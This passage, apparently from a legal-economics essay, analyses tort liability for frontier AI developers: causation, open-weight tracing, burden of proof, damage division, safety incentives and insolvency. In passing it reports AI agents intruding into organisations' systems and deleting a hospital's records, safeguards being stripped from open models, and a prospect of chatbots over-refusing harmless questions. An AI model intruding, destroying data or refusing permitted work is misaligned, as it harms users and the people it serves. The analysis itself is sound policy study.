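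The hardest choice is what to count as other available help. If two developers offer equally dangerous models, each can argue that the criminal would have used the other's, and both escape liability. The same argument would excuse almost every developer once dangerous abilities became widespread. A statute could avoid this by comparing the model only with sources of help that the same liability rule doesn't cover, which would include textbooks but not a rival's frontier model. There would still be a dispute about free models from developers that American courts cannot reach, because excluding them would make a domestic developer liable for help that criminals could easily get elsewhere.

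### When someone alters an open-weight model

Open weights also make the model harder to identify. When Hugging Face first announced the intrusion, it thought the attacker might have bypassed the safeguards of a model on a company's servers or used an unrestricted open-weight model. Both guesses were wrong, but if the attacker had run an open-weight model on his own computers, no AI company would have had a record of it, and Hugging Face might never have learned which model he used.

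Investigators might still recover the weights if the police seize the computer used in the attack. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so comparing them with published models should reveal which one the attacker started from. A distilled model is harder to trace because its weights are new.

Once the base model is identified, an expert could estimate how much its developer contributed by testing three versions on a harmless task that requires similar skills: the model as published, the same model with its safeguards removed, and the attacker's version. If they succeed 5, 45 and 50 per cent of the time, most of the dangerous ability was already in the published weights and the attacker only had to remove the safeguards. If the rates are instead 5, 8 and 50 per cent, most of it came from the attacker's changes.

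The developer should be liable for harm from the first kind of alteration, because people routinely strip the safeguards from open models. The second kind is more like buying ordinary steel and making a weapon out of it. The Future of Life Institute's bill limits liability for open-weight models to reasonably foreseeable harm, which would allow a court to draw this distinction.

Holding open-weight developers liable also has a drawback, which the Hugging Face case illustrates. The company tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack data. It used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines instead. An absolute rule would make the developer of such a model pay for attacks the model assists, without rewarding the developer for attacks the model helps to investigate.

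### Remedies for missing proof

Some victims will be unable to prove causation because the developer holds the evidence or because none exists. Legislatures and courts can help them in several ways, each of which works in only some AI cases.

#### Keeping and disclosing logs

A duty to keep logs and show them to victims suits models that run on a developer's servers. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observes that in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, the company that caused the harm held the main evidence. The firm is right that the two organisations that Anthropic reached did not detect the intrusions themselves, but wrong to say the same of Hugging Face, which noticed the intruder and stopped it. Even so, Hugging Face needed OpenAI's records to know whom to blame.

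With both sets of logs, a victim can match the times and actions recorded on her own systems against what the model was doing. Searching for a match is feasible even in very large collections. Anthropic, for example, used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged. A victim may reasonably not want to rely on the developer's own model to find evidence against the developer, so an independent expert should be able to repeat the search.

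Logs also help victims only if the company checks them. Anthropic had records from April but found the intrusions only in July, after OpenAI's announcement. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible incidents involving AI agents, so some victims may still not know that a model entered their systems. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill gives victims six years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the injury. It would be fairer to start that period when they could have discovered whose model was responsible.

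Logs of ordinary use contain private conversations, so a court should order a developer to disclose only the relevant part. A developer has no logs of an open-weight model running on a criminal's computer.

#### Reversing the burden of proof

A court can also presume causation and let the developer disprove it. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not tell whose gun it came from, so the Supreme Court of California made each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot was not his. The European product directive contains a milder presumption for defective products. If technical complexity makes causation excessively difficult to prove, and the victim shows that it is likely, the court presumes it and the manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

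A rebuttable presumption of causation suits an intrusion by an unknown agent when the evidence points to one of two or three developers, since each can search its logs to clear itself. It is much less fair to open-weight developers, who cannot show that nobody used their model and so would have to pay for attacks that didn't involve it. A legislature could first require the victim to produce some evidence of the model's identity, but many victims of open-weight misuse would have none.

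#### Paying in proportion to probability

Under proportional liability, a developer pays a share of the loss equal to the probability that its model caused it, rather than all or nothing depending on whether that probability exceeds 50 per cent. If there is a 30 per cent chance that a model caused a $100 million loss, the developer pays $30 million. Across ten such attacks, the model probably caused about three of the losses, or $300 million of harm. The developer would pay $300 million in total under proportional liability but nothing under the usual rule, because no single victim could show that causation is more likely than not.

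The approach suits misuse cases because the formula for what a model added gives the probability that a court would need. But that probability is only as reliable as the estimates of *p₀* and *p₁*, and the two sides' experts could disagree widely about them. The approach also compensates no one fully. The three victims whose losses the model caused get 30 per cent of their losses, and seven others get money they would not be owed if the true causes were known. Courts would also need to set a minimum probability, or every victim of a cyberattack could sue every developer for a small percentage of their losses.

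#### Market share

The Supreme Court of California went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a synthetic hormone prescribed to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. Sindell later developed a tumour and blamed the drug. Around 200 companies had made DES, and after so many years she could not find out which had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue companies that together had supplied a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a part of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

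Market share liability was reasonable for DES because the companies all made the drug to the same formula, so a company that sold 20 per cent of the pills had probably caused about 20 per cent of the injuries. AI models are not interchangeable. One developer might have 60 per cent of users and a model that answers 1 per cent of dangerous requests, while another has 5 per cent of users and a model that answers half. If 1,000 dangerous requests are spread in proportion to users, the large developer's model answers 6 and the small developer's answers 25. Under market share liability, the large developer would pay 12 times as much as the small one, although its model gave about a quarter as much dangerous help.

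A court could instead divide liability by each model's share of dangerous answers, but nobody has reliable figures for this across developers, especially for open-weight models. Market-share liability might still work for a group of nearly identical copies of the same open model, but it is a poor general solution for frontier AI.

### Dividing a $1.2 billion judgment

When several developers are liable, a court has to divide the damages among them. Suppose three frontier developers caused a disaster together and owe the victims $1.2 billion. The first trained the base model and bears 50 per cent of the responsibility, the second improved it and bears 30 per cent, and the third released the version that caused the harm and bears 20 per cent. Their shares are $600 million, $360 million and $240 million, but the third is insolvent and pays nothing.

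If each developer owes only its own share, the victims receive $960 million and lose the other $240 million. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the full $1.2 billion from the two solvent developers. Those two then split the missing $240 million in the ratio 50 to 30, so the first pays an extra $150 million and the second an extra $90 million.

| | Responsibility | Separate shares | Joint and several liability |
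|---|---|---|---|
| First developer pays | 50% | $600 million | $750 million |
| Second developer pays | 30% | $360 million | $450 million |
| Third developer pays | 20% | nothing | nothing |
| Victims receive | | $960 million | $1.2 billion |

The result in the last column depends on a rule for dividing the insolvent developer's share. The Future of Life Institute's bill doesn't clearly contain one, since it divides the cost only by "proportionate causal contribution", though one added sentence could settle this. As the bill stands, the second developer could argue that it owes only $360 million because its contribution is 30 per cent. If the victims had collected everything from the first developer, that developer would then be left paying $840 million.

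Joint and several liability is hard on the solvent developers, since neither is responsible for the third developer's share. But the alternative is to leave the victims without that $240 million, and they usually caused none of the harm and had no say in which companies worked together. The solvent developers could at least have checked whether their partner was able to pay.

### Contracts that move the cost

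The court's division decides who pays first, but an indemnity contract can change who pays in the end. Suppose the software company that sold the agent to the hospital had agreed to cover any claims against the developer. The hospital never signed that contract, so it can still collect its $10 million from the developer. The developer then demands that amount from the software company. If the company has only $2 million, it goes bankrupt and the developer bears the remaining $8 million.

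The ban on such contracts in the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill protects only companies that are not frontier developers. In the $1.2 billion example, the first developer could have licensed its base model on the condition that the second cover all of the first's liability. The second would then owe the whole amount, and if it had only $700 million, the first would have to pay the other $500 million.

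A developer that cannot shift its liability by contract can still spread the cost over all its customers, as Justice Traynor wanted, by raising its prices. But careful customers will pay for careless customers' accidents unless the developer can tell them apart and charge different prices.

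## How liability changes what a developer spends on safety

A developer that expects to pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to prevent some of it, even if it can pass part of the cost on to its customers. Its spending on prevention depends on the damages it expects and on what a court will ask about its conduct. Economists have a standard model of this choice, and much of the dispute over AI liability is about whether the model's assumptions hold.

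### Choosing a safety budget

The legal scholar and economist Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the model in its simplest form. A company spends an amount *x* on care. The chance of an accident is *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *H*. The expected cost to society is the sum of the two:

*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*

The best level of care is the *x* that minimizes this sum. Beyond that level, extra care costs more than the harm it prevents.

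Suppose an accident with a frontier model would do $200 billion of harm, and the developer can choose between four safety budgets. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Safety spending | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| $1 billion | 1.5% | $3 billion | $4 billion |
| $2 billion | 0.8% | $1.6 billion | $3.6 billion |
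| $5 billion | 0.6% | $1.2 billion | $6.2 billion |

The first $1 billion spent on safety prevents $3 billion of expected harm, and the second prevents another $1.4 billion. The next $3 billion together prevents only $400 million, so the developer should stop at $2 billion.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for both the precautions and the harm, so the last column also shows its own expected costs. The developer chooses to spend $2 billion on precautions without a court having to work out that this is the right amount. The court only has to establish that the model caused the harm and how large the harm was.

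This assumes that the developer could pay $200 billion and that it knows the odds. If its executives think an accident is a tenth as likely as it is at every safety budget, they expect to pay a total of $600 million with no safety spending and $1.3 billion with the smallest budget, so they spend nothing. Liability affects a developer's spending through its own estimate of the risk, so it does little to restrain an overconfident developer until the first court judgment. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would address this by requiring insurance, because an insurer would judge the risk more cautiously.

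### Finding the right standard of care

A negligence rule can produce the same spending. If a court sets the standard of care at $2 billion, a developer that spends that much owes nothing after an accident, so its total cost is $2 billion. If it spends only $1 billion, it also faces an expected $3 billion in damages, for a total of $4 billion, so it will meet the standard.

But to find that standard, the court has to estimate how much each precaution would have reduced the risk. If it sets the standard at $1 billion, the developer will spend only $1 billion, and the expected cost to society will rise from $3.6 billion to $4 billion. If the standard is too high, the developer will meet it as long as doing so costs less than $3.6 billion. Otherwise, it will spend $2 billion and accept liability. Uncertainty about the standard can also make companies overspend to avoid being wrongly found negligent.

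Courts can demand more than an industry's usual practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 case in which an American court found a tugboat's owner careless because the boat had no working radio, although most tugs did without one. The court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo, which was fairly easy because everyone knew what a radio cost and what it did. A court judging a frontier developer's safety budget would need to know *p*(*x*), the probability of an accident when the developer spends *x* on safety, and the developer itself may not know it.

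Courts also cannot observe some precautions. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives the example of a construction firm with an ageing crane. Under strict liability, the firm may replace the crane because it will have to pay for any accident. Under negligence, it may keep the crane if it expects that nobody could prove the need for a new one. An AI developer makes many similar decisions that a victim may never learn of, such as how closely to watch an agent during its first week of internal use.

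Research is the most important example. Weil argues that negligence only requires developers to follow established safety practices, whereas strict liability also gives them a financial reason to invent better ones. Suppose a developer already spends $2 billion on safety and could fund a $300 million research programme that would cut the chance of an accident from 0.8 to 0.5 per cent, preventing $600 million of expected harm. Strict liability would make the developer pay for that harm, so the programme would save it $300 million overall. Under negligence, it already owes nothing, so it would bear the $300 million cost while others got the benefit.

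This is a good reason to prefer strict liability for frontier models, because nobody yet knows how to make them reliably safe. The advantage is smaller for routine uses, where a court can look up what a competent developer does.

### When the victim could have prevented the loss

Shavell's case for strict liability doesn't fully extend to absolute liability. He assumes that a careless victim cannot recover in full, but absolute liability removes the defence that the victim was careless.

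Suppose the hospital whose records an AI agent deleted could have bought a separate backup for $50,000 a year, which would have cut the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The backup would prevent $150,000 of expected loss a year, so the hospital should buy it. If the law denies compensation to careless victims, the hospital will buy the backup. Under absolute liability, it collects $10 million with or without the backup and has no financial reason to pay for one. The developer then has to guard against a loss that the hospital could have prevented more cheaply.

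This matters less for physical injury. Shavell points out that pedestrians have a strong reason to avoid being hit by a car whether or not they would be compensated. Most people could also do little to protect themselves if an AI-assisted attack shut down the power grid. The problem is worst for businesses that use AI and can protect their own data and property. A statute could keep the defence against claims by these businesses while abolishing the exceptions for acts of strangers and acts of God. This would barely weaken deterrence, because the developer would still pay for all the harm that careful victims suffer.

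### Whether to build another model

Safety spending reduces the risk of each model, but total risk also depends on how many models a company builds and how widely it runs them. Economists call this the level of activity. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that a negligence rule does not control it. A driver who takes proper care owes nothing when he hits a pedestrian, so he has no reason to count that risk when he decides whether to drive. Under strict liability, he drives only when the trip is worth more to him than the harm he can expect to cause.

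The same is true of companies, but the effect works through prices. Under a negligence rule, careful taxi firms don't pay for the accidents they cause, so their fares are too low and people take too many taxis. Strict liability adds the expected cost of accidents to the fare.

In the illustration, each model requires $2 billion of safety spending, which still leaves $1.6 billion of expected harm. Suppose one more model would earn its developer $3 billion before those costs. Under negligence, the developer spends $2 billion, owes nothing for accidents and makes $1 billion. Under strict liability, its expected costs are $3.6 billion, so it drops the project. If nobody else benefits from the model, dropping it is the right decision, because the project would cost society $600 million more than it is worth.

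Ramakrishnan again replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless. He accepts that courts would not hold a lorry driver liable merely for choosing a longer, prettier route. But he argues that people tolerate ordinary driving and have not given AI developers similar permission to release systems that may behave dangerously.

His answer works for a single reckless release but not for decisions about how many copies of a system to run. A jury would have no obvious way to decide that a developer should have run 100,000 copies of an agent instead of a million, even though the million could cause roughly ten times as many accidents. Strict liability makes the developer consider the number of copies without requiring a jury to choose it.

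### Damages that grow with the company

In the Delhi gas case, Bhagwati wanted compensation to rise with the size of the enterprise, so that it would deter large companies. In Shavell's model, this is a mistake, because under strict liability a company takes the right amount of care only if damages equal the harm.

A version of the illustration a thousand times smaller shows why. In it, an accident does $200 million of harm, and the safety budgets are $0, $1 million, $2 million and $5 million. A large and a small developer release equally dangerous models. Because of their sizes, a court would make the large developer pay ten times the harm and the small one a quarter of it.

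| Safety spending | Cost if damages equal the harm | Large developer's cost | Small developer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6 million | $60 million | $1.5 million |
| $1 million | $4 million | $31 million | $1.75 million |
| $2 million | $3.6 million | $18 million | $2.4 million |
| $5 million | $6.2 million | $17 million | $5.3 million |

The large developer spends $5 million on safety, although the last $3 million prevents only $400,000 of expected harm. The small developer spends nothing, although $2 million would prevent $4.4 million of expected harm. The large developer also has to charge higher prices, which may drive customers to the less careful small developer.

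A company of any size gains by spending $2 million to avoid $4.4 million in damages. Bhagwati's reasoning seems intuitive because a sum that would ruin a small firm is trivial to a large one. But the Cato Institute's *Philip Morris v. Williams*, a court brief by Shavell, the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky and others, argues that companies decide based on profit, so damages equal to the harm generally give large and small ones the right incentive. A large developer whose models reach more people will also tend to cause more harm, and will pay more for that reason alone.

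One better argument for charging more than the measured harm is that courts may undervalue that harm. A company that expected to pay only the small fixed sums in India's 1991 Act would take too little care. The remedy is to put a higher value on a death, whatever the company's size.

Some companies escape liability altogether, and Polinsky and Shavell, in *Punitive Damages*, justify extra damages mainly on this ground. If victims can identify and successfully sue the developer in only one case in four, damages of four times the harm restore the right incentive. This could matter a great deal for AI because it can be hard to prove which model an attacker used. But the multiplier should depend on the developer's chance of escaping liability, not on its size. A small developer of open-weight models may be much harder to connect to an attack than a large one that keeps logs.

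*Punitive Damages and the Rule of Law* adds the legal objection that considering a defendant's wealth invites juries to punish a company for what it is and to assume misconduct that nobody has proved. The article is about punitive damages, which usually require serious wrongdoing. The objection is stronger against the Indian rule, which could impose the extra payment on a company that did nothing wrong.

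Scaling damages to a company's size also causes more harm under absolute liability than under negligence. If courts apply the standard of care accurately, a company facing inflated damages for negligence can avoid them by being careful, so it has no reason to overspend. Under absolute liability, care makes an accident less likely, but the company must still pay for any that happens, so inflated damages can lead it to overspend. A legislature that adopts absolute liability for AI should therefore omit this part of the Indian rule.

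### Benefits that go to other people

So far, the illustration includes all of the model's harm but only the developer's share of its benefits. Suppose the project that would earn $3 billion also brings other people $1 billion in benefits that the developer cannot charge for. Society then gains $4 billion at a cost of $3.6 billion, so the model is worth building, but under strict liability the developer still abandons it because it would earn only $3 billion.

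Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it forces developers to pay all the costs of their models when they receive only some of the benefits. He thinks liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market. He also expects that if developers must pay whenever someone uses a model's answer, such as one about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine, to harm himself, they will make their models refuse far too often. They may also avoid selling chatbots to the public, where some users will be mentally ill, and sell equally profitable services to businesses instead.

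Shavell replies that the law should keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits. If a blasting job does $5,000 of harm to outsiders but also brings them $1,000 of benefits, the firm should pay for the harm and receive a $1,000 subsidy. The price of the job then rises by $4,000, the net harm. In the AI illustration, a $1 billion subsidy would lead the developer to go ahead.

Weil proposes the same for AI, using grants, tax credits and prizes. He notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars on these, and considers freedom from liability a badly targeted alternative. Under negligence, the hidden subsidy to a careful developer equals the harm it causes but doesn't pay for. The largest subsidies therefore go to the activities that do the most harm to others, regardless of how much good they do.

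Ramakrishnan replies that no subsidy could be precise enough. Suppose that answering a medical question earns the developer 2 cents, gives the user a further 50 cents of benefit and causes 10 cents of expected harm. The model should answer, but under strict liability the developer loses 8 cents each time it does. A $1 billion grant for AI research wouldn't change that, because the developer could take the grant and still make the model refuse. Only a payment of at least 8 cents for each such answer would work, and the government would have to know which answers deserved it, even though people use the model in millions of different ways.

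Ramakrishnan is right about everyday questions, and making developers pay for all harm would probably make chatbots much more cautious. Negligence handles these cases better because a court can decide that answering was reasonable. As he admits, negligence can also make developers too cautious, since they fear legal costs and mistaken verdicts, but judges can dismiss weak claims early.

The objection is weaker against a rule that covers only catastrophes. Medical questions could rarely contribute to a disaster, so the developer would have little reason to refuse them. It would have reason to restrict detailed help with pathogens or attacks on power grids. That would inconvenience some honest researchers, but a developer can give them access after checking who they are. Weil expects liability mostly to push developers towards precautions that preserve a model's usefulness, which seems plausible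 when dangerous uses are a small share of all uses.

Open-weight models are a harder case. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous hacking abilities to become widespread, and publishing a model that helps defenders find weaknesses in their own systems might then do more good than harm. A developer that gives such a model away earns little from those benefits but would have to pay for attacks that use it. The government could conceivably offer a targeted subsidy here, because it would have to assess one release instead of millions of answers.

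### Looking for risks and reporting them

A developer can choose a sensible safety budget only if it investigates what its models can do, but the results may help victims sue it. According to Ramakrishnan, evidence that a model can cause a certain harm helps victims prove causation, and evidence that the company knew about the risk exposes it to punitive damages. Makers of many other dangerous products are also tempted not to investigate, but regulators often require them to test and report.

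He thinks strict liability eases one of these problems and worsens the other. Victims don't have to show fault, so proof of what the developer knew matters less, although it can still lead to punitive damages. Causation becomes almost all they have to prove, so a developer might prefer to publish a model's weights, which would make it hard for victims of an attack to show which model the attacker used. Under negligence, a court might find that publishing the weights was itself careless.

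Strict liability nevertheless gives developers a reason to look for hidden flaws, which Ramakrishnan underrates. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden flaw, and a flawed model has a 5 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm. A $20 million test would find the flaw, and fixing it would cost $100 million. Without the test, the developer faces an average of $50 million in damages. With the test, it spends an average of $30 million, including repairs. A strictly liable developer therefore tests, even if no other developer does. Under negligence, it could skip the test without being liable if courts didn't yet expect developers to run it.

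The result depends on whether victims can prove their cases. If they could prove causation only one time in five, the developer's expected damages without the test would fall to $10 million, and skipping the test would save it money. In this illustration, testing pays only if victims would succeed at least 60 per cent of the time. Duties to keep and disclose logs therefore affect deterrence as well as compensation.

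Once an accident has happened, a developer can no longer reduce its liability by preventing the harm, and disclosing the accident can help victims sue. OpenAI's disclosure, for example, gave Hugging Face the evidence for a lawsuit. A company sued for negligence can still argue that it took reasonable care, but absolute liability removes that defense, so disclosure comes close to admitting that the company owes damages. A developer that discovers an intrusion nobody else has noticed would therefore have a strong financial reason not to disclose it.

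Negligence lawsuits also bring out information, because victims have to investigate what the company did. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, accuses OpenAI of squeezing months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the damage such claims do to a company's reputation can deter it more than the money it has to pay. If victims could win without investigating, they would have less reason to uncover these details, though he expects the prospect of punitive damages to lead many of them to investigate anyway.

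Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about disclosure, arguing that thorough records of risk management reduce a responsible developer's exposure. They cite research on the nuclear industry, including interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers, that reached this conclusion. But good records help mainly by showing that the company was careful, which is a defence only if fault matters. Under absolute liability, records could still lower a developer's insurance premiums or protect it from punitive damages.

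A legislature could make honesty less risky for developers by giving safety research a legal privilege, so that victims could not use it as evidence. American law already does this in some fields. Hospitals can report errors confidentially to patient safety organisations, and courts may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a plane crash to decide claims for damages.

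A privilege for internal safety research fits strict liability better than negligence. In a negligence case, that research may be the best evidence of carelessness, and withholding it could defeat a good claim. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. The privilege should cover the developer's analysis and internal warnings but not its logs of what the model did, because many victims couldn't prove causation without the logs. It could also be limited to research that the developer shares with a regulator or other developers, so that a developer couldn't use it simply to hide bad findings.

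Ramakrishnan suggests penalties instead. A developer that loses a case would pay extra if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent independent investigators. After certain catastrophes, its directors could be personally liable for the failure to hire such investigators. These penalties would make ignorance more expensive, but they apply only after a victim has won, so a company that expects nobody to discover the harm can still hope to avoid them.

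### What happened when liability changed

Shavell reports estimates that administering lawsuits costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive, and concludes that the case for liability must rest largely on preventing accidents. Researchers have tested whether liability does prevent accidents in several industries, with mixed results.

The most direct comparison of negligence with strict liability comes from American workplaces, because states replaced the first with the second at different times in the early twentieth century. The economist James Chelius found in 1976 that deaths from machinery accidents fell after states adopted workers' compensation. In 1987 the economic historian Price Fishback found that deaths in coal mining rose. Mine owners could not easily supervise men scattered through the tunnels, and miners who earned more by working faster may have taken more risks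 once they could expect compensation.

The modern workers' compensation system seems to save lives. In 1989 the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi compared workplace death rates with the benefits that different states required. They estimated that deaths would be more than 20 per cent higher without workers' compensation.

A change in US hazardous waste law shows how companies responded when their liability weakened. The law makes companies strictly liable for cleaning up contaminated sites, but in 1998 the Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' sites. The ruling changed the law more in some parts of the country than in others. Pat Akey and Ian Appel used this difference in a 2021 study and found that toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 per cent at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection. The increase seems to have come from lower investment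 in pollution control rather than higher production, so in Shavell's model the companies changed their level of care more than their level of activity.

The evidence from oil transport is much harder to interpret. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress raised shipowners' liability in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but the same law required new tankers to have double hulls. A fall in spills after 1990 could be due to either change.

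Doctors are generally liable only for negligence, so studies of medicine can show how much the size of damages matters, but not the effect of liability without fault. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that introduced caps on some malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005, and found that hospital patients suffered more preventable harm afterwards than patients in comparison states. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where soldiers could not sue over their treatment but their families could. They found that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. These studies suggest that liability can prevent injuries but can also lead doctors to order care that does little good. Ramakrishnan fears that liability would similarly make chatbots refuse harmless questions.

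These findings are most relevant to frequent, moderately sized AI accidents, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. Developers and their insurers could learn from past claims how well each precaution works, as employers do. The findings are much less informative about catastrophes. A factory owner has decades of records on injuries and emissions, while a frontier developer has to guess the chance of a disaster that has never happened. A small error in that guess can affect safety spending more than any difference between the liability rules.

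Coal mines may be the closest parallel to AI, because a mine owner cannot see into every tunnel and a developer cannot watch everything that deployers do with its model. If the law makes the developer pay for harm and relieves deployers of responsibility, deployers may take less care, and the developer's extra spending on safety may not make up for it. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill partly avoids this problem by keeping deployers liable for their own negligence.

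## When the damage exceeds what the developer can pay

The safety-budget illustration assumed that the developer could pay for $200 billion of harm. A developer with $50 billion can lose only $50 billion, whether its model causes $50 billion of harm or $200 billion. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it owes. Its victims are only partly compensated, and the company has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it can pay for.

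### How limited assets change safety spending

Summers (1983), in *Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, analysed this problem for companies without liability insurance, and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, added insurance. In Shavell's model, a strictly liable company weighs its safety spending *x* against the damages it expects to pay, but it can't pay more than its assets *A*. If *A* is smaller than the harm *H*, the company minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*A* instead of *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of the harm.

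The table shows the developer's expected cost in the $200 billion illustration at three levels of assets. For simplicity, it does not subtract safety spending from those assets.

| Safety spending | Chance of an accident | Cost with assets of $200 billion | Cost with assets of $100 billion | Cost with assets of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | $6 billion | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |
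| $1 billion | 1.5% | $4 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.75 billion |
| $2 billion | 0.8% | $3.6 billion | $2.8 billion | $2.4 billion |
| $5 billion | 0.6% | $6.2 billion | $5.6 billion | $5.3 billion |

With $200 billion in assets, the developer spends $2 billion on safety, as before. With $100 billion, the second billion of safety spending saves it only $700 million in expected damages, so it stops at $1 billion. With $50 billion, even the first billion saves it only $750 million, so it spends nothing. It drops the second billion when its assets fall below about $143 billion, and the first when they fall below about $67 billion.

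Limited assets also encourage companies to take on projects they should drop. In Shavell's example, an electric utility builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, because the utility itself has only $100 million to lose. Similarly, a developer with $50 billion would build the extra model, which earns $3 billion, while a developer able to pay for all the harm would drop it. The developer with $50 billion would spend nothing on safety and expect to keep $1.5 billion after damages, even though the model would cause $6 billion of expected harm.

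### Whether negligence works better

As a developer's assets shrink, negligence preserves the incentive to take care better than strict liability does, because a developer can avoid liability altogether by meeting the standard of care. Suppose a court requires $2 billion of safety spending. The developer with $100 billion will comply, because its cheapest option below that standard would cost $2.5 billion. It will keep complying until its assets fall to about $67 billion.

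Ramakrishnan uses this argument against strict liability for catastrophes. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster. A disaster would do $5 trillion of damage under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the other. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful. He adds that a company's lawyers can then tell its executives that good testing may save the company from ruin, which they could not say under strict liability.

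This is a disadvantage of absolute liability, but another of his examples shows how little negligence can do when a developer's assets are far smaller than the harm. A developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm. The best safety programme costs $200 million and cuts the chance of disaster to 0.1 per cent. With no programme, the chance is 2 per cent, and because the developer can pay at most $5 billion, it expects to pay $100 million. No rule about damages can make it worth spending $200 million to avoid paying $100 million. Negligence could get the developer to adopt a weaker $50 million programme, but only if the court required no more than that. *Disappearing Defendants V. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) also disputes the general view that insolvency is less of a problem under negligence.

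### What the illustration leaves out

The illustration includes only the money a court can take. After a disaster, the developer could also lose its customers, staff and permission to operate, and its owners would lose its future profits. If a disaster would destroy a company worth $200 billion, the owners lose $200 billion whatever the court awards. Spending $2 billion on safety is then their cheapest choice even without liability. Deterrence therefore depends on everything the owners would lose, even though victims can collect compensation only from what is left.

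Executives may personally lose their jobs, their reputations and a fortune in company shares. They could also go to prison under a law like the Hawley–Murphy bill, and Shavell suggests criminal penalties for people whom the loss of their assets would not deter. But executives whose wealth rises with the share price may gain a great deal by releasing a model early. The worst case is a company already running out of money, since a risky release could save it and it has little left to lose.

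### What a developer's valuation is worth to victims

The leading developers look rich enough to pay for a large accident. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, and a share sale the following month valued OpenAI at $500 billion. If each company could lose its whole valuation and nothing else in the illustration changed, both would spend the full $2 billion on safety.

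A developer's valuation mostly reflects the profits that investors expect, and victims can't collect expected profits. After a disaster, customers might leave, regulators might order the model off the market, and investors might stop covering the company's losses. The model, one of the developer's most valuable possessions, might be impossible to sell. In a bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as computer chips, would also be paid before the victims.

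Physical assets are a better guide to what victims could collect, but many of the assets developers use belong to other companies. Ramakrishnan cites a report that big American technology companies will spend more than $700 billion on AI in 2026. Much of that money will buy chips and data centres, but a developer that rents computing power from a cloud provider doesn't own them. Google is in a stronger position because it has other profitable businesses that could survive an AI accident. Still, Ramakrishnan thinks some disasters would bankrupt "even the most deep-pocketed developers".

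### Reaching the parent company

A rich parent company helps victims only if the law lets them collect from it. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but don't owe the company's debts, and a parent is legally a shareholder in its subsidiary. Akey and Appel (2019) explain the familiar drawback in *The Limits of Limited Liability*. When a firm's assets are too small to cover what it might owe, it can profit from behaviour that harms society.

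Suppose a group worth $1 trillion puts its frontier model in a subsidiary with $50 billion. If victims can sue only the subsidiary, the group's cheapest choice is to spend nothing on safety, although it could easily pay for all $200 billion in damage. The Indian rule could make this worse, because a court that scaled damages to the subsidiary's resources alone might reduce the award itself, as well as the amount victims can collect.

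Courts sometimes make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. They usually do this only if the parent abused the subsidiary's separate legal status, for example by mixing the two companies' money or using the subsidiary for fraud. Setting up a subsidiary to limit liability is generally legal. Shavell argues that making related parties pay reduces risk to the extent that they have assets and can control the company. This supports liability for a parent that runs an AI laboratory, but not for a pension fund that owns 1 per cent of it.

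A statute can make the parent directly liable, but its wording matters. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the hazardous waste law makes a parent liable as the operator of a subsidiary's plant only if the parent managed or directed the plant's own operations. General control of the subsidiary isn't enough. Akey and Appel found that toxic emissions rose after this ruling and that the less solvent subsidiaries drove the rise, as Shavell's theory would predict.

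The managerial-authority test in the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill leaves a similar gap. The bill would be harder to evade if it also covered any company that controls a majority of the developer's votes.

Another option is to require every developer to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell objects that this shuts out companies that could afford the risk they create. A chemical plant might be able to cause several million dollars of damage, but its expected losses might be only $100,000 because an accident is unlikely. A $2 million minimum would exclude firms that would willingly pay the $100,000. For frontier AI, a $200 billion minimum would leave the field to a few giant companies. Compulsory insurance would exclude fewer firms. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make other AI companies share any excess damages according to how risky each one is.

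### Whether dangerous work moves to small firms

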